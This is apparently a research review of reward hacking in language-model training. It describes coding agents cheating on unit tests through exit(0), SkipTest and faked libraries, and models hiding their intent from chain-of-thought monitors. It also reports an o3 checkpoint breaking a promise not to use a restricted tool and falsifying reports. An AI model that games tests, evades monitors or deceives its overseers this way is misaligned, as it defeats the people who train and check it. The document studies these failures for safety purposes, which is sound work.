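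- The video-editing agent in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) earned rewards for good habits such as inspecting its material. After update 30, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell. It went on gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a finished edit.

All of these policies learned to produce too much of something that was useful in moderation. For the video-editing agent, the researchers lowered the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30, so that it guided only early training. This reduced the hacking, but the agent's average score across three types of task was 0.568, only slightly above the 0.559 for an agent trained only on outcomes.

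Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested step graders more systematically. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems using only a process reward model's scores. Its reward rose above 0.9 while its accuracy stayed below 4%. A model this small would have struggled with these problems anyway, so the low accuracy is weaker evidence than the near-perfect reward. The researchers attributed 43% of the rise in reward to changes in style.

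The policies trained with Skywork's grader learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning, while those trained with Qwen's learned to write very short text that avoided errors by saying little. Qwen's grader uses the minimum step score, so the short text is another example of the weakness in the table's last row.

Tiwari and colleagues also searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The best string raised the average score given by Skywork's smaller grader from 0.24 to 0.95, but the same search failed completely against Qwen's grader. A developer who tested Qwen's grader only this way might have thought it was safe to train against.

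### DeepSeek's change of course

DeepSeek tried step graders early in its work on R1 but gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the reasons from the company's original report. It was difficult to define a step in general reasoning or to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Using a model to judge the steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and would have required DeepSeek to keep retraining that model.

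The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* extends the objection to any neural reward model for reasoning tasks, including those that score only outcomes. DeepSeek used reward models for general requests, but limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. Using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. The helpfulness grader saw only the final summary, so DeepSeek's concern wasn't limited to graders that read reasoning.

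Less than a year later, DeepSeek was again using a language model to grade a model's working, because rule-based checks can't assess proofs. A proof often has no final answer to compare with a reference. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to read a problem and a proof, list any faults, and give a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. They used the verifier's scores to train a model that writes proofs.

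The verifier's reward initially depended on how close its score was to an expert's, so it could score a bad proof correctly, list faults that didn't exist, and still receive full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained just as accurate.

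The proof-writing model also had to assess its own proof. If we ignore formatting, its reward was

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gave itself, and m is the rating of its self-assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof and honestly says so earns up to 0.24. If it claims that the proof is perfect, it earns nothing. This discourages the kind of overselling that web agents and coding agents often do, provided that the verifier's own score is right.

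DeepSeek kept training the verifier as the policy improved, rather than leaving it fixed while the policy learned to exploit its weaknesses. The company ran the verifier many times on difficult new proofs, checked the faults it reported, and used the results to train it further. Human experts judged that the system's final proofs solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. This is good evidence that a policy can learn from a grader of written working without merely learning to fool it, although it took far more effort than checking answers.

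Other developers have kept step graders but limited what they can reward. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, Posterior-GRPO adds a reward for reasoning only if the model's code passes its tests, and PAPO uses step scores only to compare responses that are already correct. Under either rule, a response of "Thank you." earns nothing, and a sound solution to the mask problem can still earn more than the one with two days in a day. But a model that passes the tests by cheating would still qualify for the extra reward.

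The survey also describes a method that rewards the change in score from one step to the next. These changes add up to the last score minus the first, so filler steps in between don't increase the total reward.

A program can also check steps without a learned grader. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model builds its solution from defined operations, and the program checks whether each one meets its specification. Persuasive wording has no effect on this check. However, it tests only what the specification includes, and few kinds of work break down so neatly into operations.

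### Explanations that leave out the real reason

Step graders usually check whether a step is correct. It is harder to check whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) created two situations in which a model could gain by leaving something out of its explanation.

In the first task, Llama 3.1 8B had to answer a mathematics question. Its prompt included a "math book" containing the solution and an instruction not to use the book's solutions. In the second task, it had to choose "his" or "her" for a sentence about a worker, such as a toolmaker, without relying on stereotypes about the profession. The model explained its reasoning in both tasks, and a reward model scored the explanation and answer together.

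The reward model gave higher scores to correct answers and lower scores to responses that admitted to using the solutions. It could not detect whether a response that didn't mention the solutions had used them. The highest-scoring strategy was therefore to copy the answer and present it as original work.

Even without training, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses increased accuracy on the mathematics questions from 74.7% to 93.3%, while the share of responses that admitted to using the solutions fell from 2.2% to 1.2%. In the second situation, stereotypical answers rose from 56.9% to 73.1%, and admissions rose by a smaller amount.

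To address this, the researchers gave the reward model evidence about what had caused the answer. They removed the solution from the prompt, or replaced the profession with a neutral word such as "person", and ran the model again. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response saying that the model had used the forbidden information. The reward model then scored the response with that sentence included.

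They tested two rules for adding the admission. The broad rule added it whenever the two answers differed. The narrow rule also required the original answer to be the one the forbidden information suggested. For each rule, they generated pairs of better and worse responses and trained the model to prefer the better ones.

The table shows how often the trained models gave an unfaithful explanation, one that didn't mention the forbidden information even though the answer depended on it. The figures are for majority answers over 16 attempts.

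| Training | Mathematics questions | Pronoun questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 12.7% |
| Smaller reward model | 35.8% | 12.4% |
| Smaller reward model, broad rule | 33.5% | 3.5% |
| Smaller reward model, narrow rule | 29.9% | 4.4% |
| Larger reward model | 39.0% | 26.0% |
| Larger reward model, broad rule | 34.6% | 11.1% |
| Larger reward model, narrow rule | 34.3% | 15.2% |

Ordinary training made unfaithful explanations more common in three of the four cases. The added evidence reduced unfaithful explanations in all of these comparisons, and in 14 of 16 when the researchers also counted single answers. On the mathematics questions, all the trained models were still worse than the original, even with the added evidence.

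Hiding the explanation from the reward model would have removed the incentive to write a misleading one. But the reward model would still have preferred correct answers, so the policy could have gone on copying them. Giving the reward model evidence that the policy didn't write works against both the copying and the false account of it. Developers therefore have a third option besides showing a grader the reasoning or hiding it.

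The researchers knew exactly which information to remove, but in ordinary training a developer would have to guess what might be improperly influencing each answer and run the model again to test each guess. The answer can also change by chance, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. The approach could still be practical for a short list of known problems, such as leaked solutions or an applicant's sex.

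### The argument over process supervision

By 2025, many safety researchers were more worried about rewarding reasoning than about failing to reward it. That July, researchers from several organisations published a paper in which they asked developers to preserve their ability to monitor models' reasoning. In the online discussion that followed, one researcher recalled that the safety community had agreed a couple of years earlier that process supervision was a good idea, and asked why it had lost support.

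Rohin Shah disagreed that there had been such a consensus. Shah remembered many people at OpenAI wanting to reward outcomes for safety reasons, to avoid putting pressure on the chain of thought. Shah estimated that perhaps five to ten people out of thousands at Google DeepMind had been keen on process supervision for safety.

Shah still favoured process supervision, but not for every task. Shah had never seen a reason to avoid outcome rewards on short tasks with checkable answers, and thought the choice mattered much more for long tasks whose results are hard to judge. Shah considered MONA, a method recently published by Shah and colleagues, the most direct experimental work on the safety idea behind process supervision.

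MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it:

credit for action t = r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + …

MONA cuts off the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's judgement, a_t, of how useful the action is likely to be:

credit for action t = r_t + a_t

Suppose an agent writes tests, then code, and earns a reward if the code passes. Ordinary training can teach it to write tests that check nothing, because the reward for passing also reinforces the step in which it wrote the tests. Under MONA, the agent's only reward for writing the tests is the overseer's approval, and an overseer who reads them has no reason to approve of empty ones. Uesato and colleagues made a similar argument about manipulating users.

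MONA has at least two limits. The overseer may not recognise a good action whose benefits are hard to foresee, so the agent may never learn it. The overseer can also misjudge a single action, and the agent can still learn to exploit that mistake. But the agent can't easily learn a multi-step hack whose first step looks pointless or harmful.

Other participants didn't want to reward reasoning at all, because they worried that companies would train it to look good. One participant thought that process and outcome rewards were worth exploring separately, but that mixing them would be bad and process rewards alone wouldn't produce competitive models.

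The reward model in *Truthful or Fabricated?* shows how mixing rewards for answers and explanations can go wrong. It favored correct answers, which encouraged the policy to copy the solution, and acceptable explanations, which encouraged the policy not to mention the copying. *DeepSeekMath-V2* is some evidence against the doubt about competitiveness, at least in mathematics, since its main reward came from a grader that read the working.

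The two sides were partly talking about different things. MONA rewards actions one at a time and doesn't require the overseer to read the agent's private reasoning. Someone who wants to keep that reasoning free of training pressure could therefore accept MONA and still object to a grader that scores the chain of thought line by line.

### Working written to be read

The models in the early studies had no private reasoning to hide from graders. The steps that Lightman and colleagues asked people to label were the model's solution, written in full for the reader. Reasoning models can now think at length in private and then write a clean solution, with all its steps, in the visible output.

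A grader can score the reasoning steps in a model's output without seeing its chain of thought. In the notation of the opening section, the reward is still R(x, y), but y now contains steps as well as an answer. A developer who hides the chain of thought can therefore keep a form of process supervision by asking the policy to show its working in the output and rewarding the quality of that working. DeepSeek's verifier would fit this design because it needs only the problem and the written proof.

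The model can still pad or decorate its visible steps, so every hack of a step grader described above remains possible. But the hacks would appear in text meant for the grader, and nothing in the model's private drafts would lower its reward. Feedback spillover, described earlier, might still put some indirect pressure on that private reasoning.

Hiding the chain of thought from graders means they can't correct it directly. If a model's private reasoning is vague or has little to do with its answer, rewarding a tidy solution may not improve that reasoning. Yu and colleagues' worked examples could substitute for direct correction, because they improved the reasoning through imitation before any reward was involved.

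How much is lost by hiding the reasoning also depends on what the reasoning is for. A proof is valid or invalid regardless of how the model found it, so a grader that reads the whole proof has most of what it needs. When a model recommends whom to hire, however, it may give a reasonable explanation that had nothing to do with its choice. Running the model again without the applicant's sex would be better evidence of whether sex affected the choice than anything the model writes in its hidden reasoning or its explanation.

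## Coding agents that cheat on tests

Code is easier to grade than a proof or an explanation because a developer can run it instead of relying on a judge to understand it. Nothing in an agent's reasoning can change whether its code passes a unit test, so these tests are about as reasoning-blind as a grader can be. Yet coding agents have found many ways to cheat on them.

### Passing the tests without doing the work

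Baker and colleagues monitored what was then OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model as it trained on coding tasks. The model received a software repository and had to add a feature so that all the unit tests passed. Two exploits spread to nearly every training environment.

In the first, the agent's code called exit(0), which ends a program and reports success. Because of a bug, the agent could quit this way before all the tests had run and still earn the reward. On one task, it reasoned that the file reader it was supposed to write would be hard, and that quitting was "unnatural but tests might pass".

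The second exploit misused SkipTest, a signal in Python's testing tools that makes the test runner skip a test. The agent raised it from the functions that the tests were supposed to check, so the tests stopped without failing.

Other exploits worked only on particular tasks. OpenAI normally stopped the agent from editing the tests, so the agent sometimes edited a library the tests relied on. In one case, it made a verification function always return "true". On another task, it wrote a program that opened the test file while running, looked up the expected value and returned it. When pandas, a data-analysis library, kept producing an error, the agent replaced the library with a local imitation, then deleted or gutted 19 other files until the tests passed. It also found a compiled copy of a reference solution left in a task, decompiled it and copied the code.

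All of these hacks were in the agent's code or commands, the only places a hack can be when the grader can't see the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning could not have prevented any of them, because the tests never used it.

### How many hacks a monitor can see

The case for hiding reasoning also assumes that hacks are easy to find in visible output. To test this, Baker and colleagues gave GPT-4o two versions of the agent's work, one with only its actions and outputs and one that also included its reasoning. The two widespread hacks made a good test because the researchers could count them with a simple text search.

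| Monitor | What it read | exit(0) hacks caught | SkipTest hacks caught | Both kinds | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Actions, outputs and reasoning | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

Precision here is the share of a monitor's alerts that involved one of the two widespread hacks. If an agent committed 1,000 of these hacks, GPT-4o would catch 600 without the reasoning and, at 81% precision, raise about 140 other alerts. With the reasoning, it would catch 950 and, at 77% precision, raise about 280 other alerts.

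Some of those other alerts were correct. The text search recognised only exit(0) and SkipTest, so an alert about the imitation pandas library would have counted as a false alarm. When the researchers looked into bursts of other alerts, they often found hacks aimed at a particular task. The monitor that read the reasoning may therefore have been more precise than the measured 77%, though nobody counted how many of the extra alerts were real.

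The researchers wrote the text search to look for specific hacks, so it found hacks that GPT-4o missed in the code. A call to exit(0) is normal in many programs, and its purpose can be hard to work out from the code if nobody has seen the trick before. The agent's reasoning often explained why the call was there.

Even with access to the agent's reasoning, GPT-4o sometimes detected a hack but judged it acceptable. In one published example, it detected the early exit but passed the work because the agent had also written some correct code. In another, it judged that the agent had skipped tests only for optional features. GPT-4o-mini did much worse, partly because it often gave no verdict.

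These figures date from early 2025, and a newer monitor might find many more hacks from the code alone. They also come from hacks that take some planning. Baker and colleagues found that reading the reasoning helped less with simple tricks, such as special formatting or trigger phrases that fool a reward model. A policy that submits only "{" to a mathematics judge may have no plan to write down in its reasoning.

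### A monitor outside the reward

A developer might want to reward clean-looking reasoning too, but in Baker and colleagues' experiments this eventually taught a model to hide its intent while it kept cheating. The alternative is to hide the reasoning from the grader and show it to a monitor whose verdict doesn't affect the reward. The tests still decide what training reinforces, and the developer keeps the better chance of finding out how the agent passed them. (The separation has to hold in practice, and developers have sometimes shown reasoning to a grader by accident.)

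Developers can also use failed hacks to improve a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. The review *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's code and actions may look acceptable even though its reasoning describes an attempt to exploit the tests. Innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence that a suspicious action was harmless, because the agent may not have written down everything.

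Keeping the monitor out of the reward doesn't guarantee candid reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models with rewards that contradicted their instructions and never depended on their reasoning. In one task, they told the model to stay within a word limit but rewarded it for exceeding the limit. In another, they asked it to compare two responses that people liked equally and rewarded it for favouring the one written by Google's Gemini. In the third, they asked for working code but rewarded only code that passed some tests and failed others.

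By the end of training, the models exploited the flawed reward in at least 93% of responses on the first two tasks and in 59% on the coding task. A monitor that read only the reasoning flagged 18% of the hacked responses on average. Models often reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote up to three times as much. On the coding task, the reasoning in some runs shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped only a little, and not at all on the comparison task.

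In Baker and colleagues' experiments without a penalty, by contrast, a monitor that read only the reasoning eventually caught nearly all the cheating. This is probably because changing a test file takes deliberate steps, while a model can run past a word limit without planning to. Yan and Hewitt's monitor was also at a disadvantage because, unlike a developer's monitor, it couldn't see the output. Counting words would have exposed every hack on the first task. The bias towards Gemini is more worrying because a lopsided score for one pair of responses doesn't look suspicious until someone compares many such scores.

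Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy. After a first training run, another model compared high-scoring and low-scoring outputs and guessed what the reward favoured. They then trained the original model again, adding this guess to the prompt for half of its responses. They removed the guess before updating the model, so that it learned to mention what the reward really favoured without being told. The monitor then flagged 85% of hacked responses, up from 18%, but it also raised more false alarms about properly trained models.

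This makes hacking easier to see but reduces it only slightly, from an average rate of 87% to 79%. The guess may be more useful than the second training run. One guess correctly identified the preference for Gemini, and a developer who read it could fix the reward.

### Repairing, discarding and penalising

When a monitor flags a response, the developer can fix the environment, discard the response so the model doesn't learn from it, or subtract a penalty from its reward.

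The rates of the two widespread hacks fell quickly and sharply after Baker and colleagues fixed the bugs. Fixing a bug also stops the instances of a hack that the monitor missed, so the monitor only has to find one clear example. If its misses were independent, a monitor that catches 60% of hacks would have a 94% chance of catching at least one of three examples. The extra recall from reading the reasoning therefore matters most for rare hacks. The researchers noticed the exit(0) hack at about the same time as the monitor detected it.

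Some flaws can't be repaired this way. A developer can delete a leaked solution, but can't remove a judge's bias toward confident language by fixing a single line. Repair also takes human time, while software can discard or penalise responses automatically.

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compared the two automatic methods. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems and told it that a function called run_tests() would check its answers. The model could replace this function with its own version. Without any intervention, it learned to hack on 79% of test problems.

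With a monitor that was always right, penalties reduced hacking to about zero and discarding reduced it to 0.9%. With either method, the model was at least as good at honest programming as one trained with the loophole closed, which is roughly what a perfect fix would achieve.

Hacking could rise even though training discarded every hack, because the monitor flagged a response only if it passed the model's own tests and failed the real ones. A correct solution that also replaced run_tests() was still rewarded, so the model could keep learning to replace the function. Some of its wrong solutions then became hacks. Penalizing hacks counteracts this by making the model less likely to write its own tests, but discarding them does not.

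With imperfect monitors, discarding flagged responses preserved programming ability slightly better than penalizing them, by 2.3 percentage points at similar monitor strength. But hacking rose above 20% in four of the runs that discarded responses and in only one that penalized them. In one of the discarding runs, the monitor flagged more than half of the responses, which left few to learn from and gave the hacks it missed a large influence. Penalties did more damage when the monitor wrongly flagged honest work, because the model could learn to avoid harmless features of good code.

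These comparisons are rough because each set-up had only three runs. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also found that penalties preserved real performance. Removing hacks from the examples used to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning preserved it too, and kept hacking near zero throughout the later training.

### When penalties stop working

The later study by Wong and colleagues used ten runs for each set-up and was less encouraging. Most runs still ended in hacking when an ordinary judge or probe supplied the penalty. (A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text.)

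Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. A successful hack earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The penalty was 3 points. With a monitor that catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, the average rewards are

hack: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

where 0.35 is roughly how often an honest attempt solved the problem by the time hacking took off. Honesty pays better here. But the main judge, Qwen3 235B, caught only 67.3% of hacks before training and wrongly flagged 3.5% of other responses. Putting those figures into the same formulas gives about 1.48 for a hack and 1.45 for an honest attempt, so cheating still paid slightly better even with the penalty.

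The judge's accuracy then fell by 43% in the first three runs as the policy learned to evade it. Three other judges not used in training lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the same responses, so a second judge kept in reserve is not a fully independent check.

The policy wrote no reasoning in these experiments, and its persuasion appeared in the visible output. Explanations followed the code in 5% of hacks without a monitor and 29% with the judge's penalty. The share of hacks that printed a list of labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature was only weakly linked to the judge's mistakes, so neither alone explains much of the evasion. But both resemble the web agents' confident messages, and hiding reasoning would not affect either feature.

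Wong and colleagues also made artificial monitors whose mistakes were random. These suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern for a policy to exploit. Real judges that had looked about equally good before training also led to different results. Models trained with the more capable GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B.

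Small penalties failed because hacking still increased the reward, but large penalties can also fail because they can dominate the reward. When the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, the policy in 40% of runs learned to lower that score instead of solving problems, and ended up writing only wrong answers.

Discarding had a clear advantage over penalties with probes, but brought no benefit with judges. Penalties led the policy to change its internal activity so that the probe detected hacks less often. This didn't happen with discarding, though the policy could still use hacks that the probe had never detected.

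Neither study tested a monitor that could read the model's reasoning. Such a monitor would matter even if it were used only to discard attempts, because a hack with candid reasoning would get no reward, while the same hack without that reasoning would keep its reward. Training as a whole would then depend on the reasoning, even though the tests still couldn't see it.

### Selection without a penalty

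This selection can happen even with a very good monitor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy produces 1,000 hacks and describes the cheating in its reasoning for 900 of them. The monitor catches 98% of the described hacks and 60% of the other 100. It misses 58 hacks, of which 18 were described and 40 were not. The share of undescribed hacks rises from 10% of all hacks to 69% of those that still earn a reward.

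Fixing the flaws that agents exploit has a weaker version of the same effect. Fixing the exit(0) bug stops every agent from exploiting it, whether or not the agent's reasoning mentions the plan, so training does not directly reward leaving the plan out. But developers fix only the flaws they find. If the monitor finds flaws by reading the agent's reasoning, an exploit that agents never describe may stay open and become more common. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they had not seen evidence of it.

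A similar problem arises after training. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that rerunning an agent until the monitor stays silent selects for work that gets past the monitor. If an agent always cheats and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of escaping notice, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 32 attempts will get through. Baker and colleagues allowed up to 32 attempts with an agent that had never been penalized for its reasoning. Midway through training, the rate of accepted cheating stayed low, so the independence assumed in the 81% figure evidently did not hold. However, the agent often produced no accepted solution, which left the developer without a usable answer.

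In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested monitors with deliberate blind spots. In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine a list of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model returned both its solution and the code to test that solution. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed or by removing the rule about using each number once. The monitor detected only the first hack.

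With a penalty, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the rule in about 26% of its attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer relying on this monitor would have seen no alerts and might have thought the problem was solved, although much of the hacking had moved to another line of the same test.

In six simpler environments with a much smaller model, discarding and penalties both left the model using almost only the hacks that its monitor couldn't recognise. One environment gave extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to an answer. The monitor missed "indeed", and under penalties the model learned to use it consistently. The researchers chose environments where they expected penalties to fail this way, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

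Their alternative uses the monitor to choose which part of the model learns from each response. They added two small sets of new parameters to the model. Flagged responses updated only one set, while the rest updated both. After training, the researchers removed the set that learned from the flagged responses. The monitor never changed the reward, so evading it earned the model no extra reward.

Before the removal, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of its attempts. Afterwards, it almost never used any hack, and it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. The hacks that the monitor couldn't recognise had not spread, probably because the model was already getting full reward from the one the monitor could recognise. The method doesn't always work this well. Useful skills can end up in the part the developer removes, and the model often did worse at the intended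 task than it did with penalties. The monitors were also simple rules rather than judges.

### Confessions

A developer can also ask the model to report its own cheating. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method OpenAI has tested. After completing a task, the model writes a second text that lists what a good answer should have achieved, assesses whether its answer did so, and notes any uncertainties. A judge rewards this confession only for honesty. A model that cheated keeps its reward for the task and can earn another for admitting what it did.

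A model could try to fool the confession judge too, but the incentives are different. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes 10% of the time and a hack passes 50%, so training favours the hack. A false denial in the model's confession might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but the model can easily show the judge how it cheated. If the judge accepts that admission more than 50% of the time, training favours an honest confession.

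OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. In one task, the model had to write a letter in the voice of a famous chef, with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training continued, the judge became less accurate at spotting these failures, but the model's confessions became more accurate, and eventually it almost always admitted the failures in them. The hack was in the letter, so hiding the reasoning would not have removed it.

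Confessions give developers a text they can train for honesty without putting pressure on the model's reasoning. They can also work for models that write no reasoning. But they are not yet a proven replacement for reading a model's reasoning. In many of Barak and colleagues' early comparisons, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though in some cases confessions helped. Those tests mostly measured whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, so they provide little evidence about whether confessions or reasoning better reveal reward hacking.

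Models confess less reliably when they are confused than when they have cheated on purpose. A confession can also be honest but incomplete. In tests of whether models would deliberately do badly to avoid a rule against deploying high scorers, some admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why. The fixed format of a confession may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about but that could appear in free-form reasoning.

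The argument for honesty is also weaker when the model says nothing went wrong. A judge can check the specifics of an admission, but confirming a denial can be as hard as grading the original work. If a model learns which denials the judge will believe, confessing may no longer be the easiest way to earn the reward.

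## Models that learn what their grader rewards

A model could learn to skip tests, submit a lone bracket or invent a usage policy as a specific habit, without any notion of a grader. It could also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and supplying it. Hiding the reasoning removes one way to mislead the grader, but this strategy would still favor finding another.

Researchers call this tendency reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that always skips difficult tests may be hacking out of habit, without seeking reward. The team notes in its summary,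 *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), that a reward-seeker may also behave well and not hack at all.

### Learning from the score alone

A policy can learn what its grader rewards without ever seeing a score, because training changes the policy's weights after each one. Suppose a policy can approach a task in two ways. It can do what the user asked, which earns the reward with probability m. Or it can follow clues about the grader, such as a visible test file, which earns the reward with probability a. If it follows the clues with probability p, its average reward is

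J = p·a + (1 − p)·m

Let θ be the log-odds of following the clues, log(p / (1 − p)). Then

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(a − m)

Training pushes the policy towards relying on the clues whenever they predict the reward better than the user's request does. In the opening section's example of editing the tests, a − m is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

What the grader reads matters here only if it changes a or m. Hiding the reasoning should therefore weaken the motive if it makes the grader more accurate, as it might for a web-agent judge as easily misled as GPT-4o. It could strengthen the motive if it makes the grader less accurate. It has no effect when the grader is a set of unit tests, since they don't read the reasoning.

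Training also rewards a general strategy in more environments than a specific trick. If a policy trains in 100 environments, each with a different flaw, exploiting one flaw raises its reward in one environment, but looking for whatever the grader checks could raise it in all 100. Højmark and colleagues make a similar argument, and expect more reinforcement learning to make models more likely to discover this strategy and rely on it.

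This argument shows that reward-seeking can increase a model's reward, but not that any model has learned to do it. When the grader is accurate, an honest policy gets the same reward as a reward-seeking one and behaves identically.

### Giving models false beliefs about the grader

To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They could have put the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. They used fine-tuning instead:

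1. They chose a harmless feature of Python code, such as whether the model builds a list with a compact expression (a comprehension) or an explicit loop. The other two features were the type of quotation marks and the way the code handles errors.
2. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, from a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one style. It wrote as many in which another party prefers the opposite style. That party was the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.
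3. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on both sets of documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies wrote code for the same tasks, and the researchers compared how often each used the style.

The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. If R is the share of responses that use style f, G is the grader and D is the other party, then

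gap = R(G wants f, D wants the opposite) − R(G wants the opposite, D wants f)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The researchers usually report the gap in log-odds because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

The measurement needs documents that describe both parties' preferences. It failed in early trials, where the documents described only one party's preference. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions.

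The researchers tested the finished method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method always identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it still showed the version trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader, though less than the original model did. The method therefore seems more reliable for measuring how a model changes than for determining whose wishes the model puts first.

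### The gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the training of OpenAI's o3, all from reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features and two directions. The copies wrote code for 14 sets of tasks.

On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was paired with. The gaps in pairs without the grader changed much less. The table gives the estimated probability that each gap grew at all.

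| Pair | All responses | Responses that recalled the beliefs correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grader and users | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Grader and OpenAI's leadership | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Grader and EU law | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Users and OpenAI's leadership | 0.623 | 0.638 |
| Users and EU law | 0.980 | 0.889 |
| OpenAI's leadership and EU law | 0.835 | 0.598 |

These probabilities are too extreme because they account only for chance variation between responses. The researchers fine-tuned only one copy per setting, and all the checkpoints came from a single training run. The gap between the grader and users clearly grew on short Python tasks, but it probably shrank on coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma.

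Later checkpoints mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning, so the gap might have grown because they remembered the grader's preference better, rather than because they became more inclined to satisfy it. The last column counts only responses whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the pattern remains. But this filter discarded nearly all of the early checkpoint's responses on ten of the 14 sets, so it is a weak check for those sets.

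### Breaking a promise

A preference for one kind of quotation mark is harmless. For a more serious test, Højmark and colleagues wrote documents in which honesty conflicted with finishing the task. One copy of each checkpoint learned from them that the grader rewarded completing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only with a restricted editing tool. To get access, they had to promise a supervisor never to use it.

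| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

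The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed because it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. This is encouraging because it suggests that a developer who really does reward honesty will get more of it, but this honesty may last only as long as the model believes that someone is grading it.

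In one transcript, the late checkpoint wrote that OpenAI's leadership treated broken commitments as failures. It reasoned that the unit tests would fail if it kept its commitment, described its own plan as "explicit deception", and carried out the plan.

### What the graders could see

We can't tell from the o3 results whether hiding the reasoning affects this motive, because Højmark and colleagues do not specify what the graders in that training run could read. The growing gap is therefore not evidence against either reasoning-blind or reasoning-aware graders.

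Two other models in the paper are more informative. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, another open model, on coding tasks scored by unit tests, without supervising their reasoning steps. Both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues had no part in that training. They used the same documents and settings as before.

For comprehensions on short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the reward hacker. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points before the training and 15 after. This matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned reward-seeking more strongly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that one exploit.

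Both models were graded by unit tests, which don't check reasoning, yet both became more responsive to what they believed a grader would reward. This is fairly good evidence that hiding the reasoning does not remove the motive. It doesn't show whether a grader with access to the reasoning would have made the motive stronger or weaker, because no counterpart of either model was trained with such a grader. Redwood also set out to produce reward hackers, so ordinary training may have a smaller effect.

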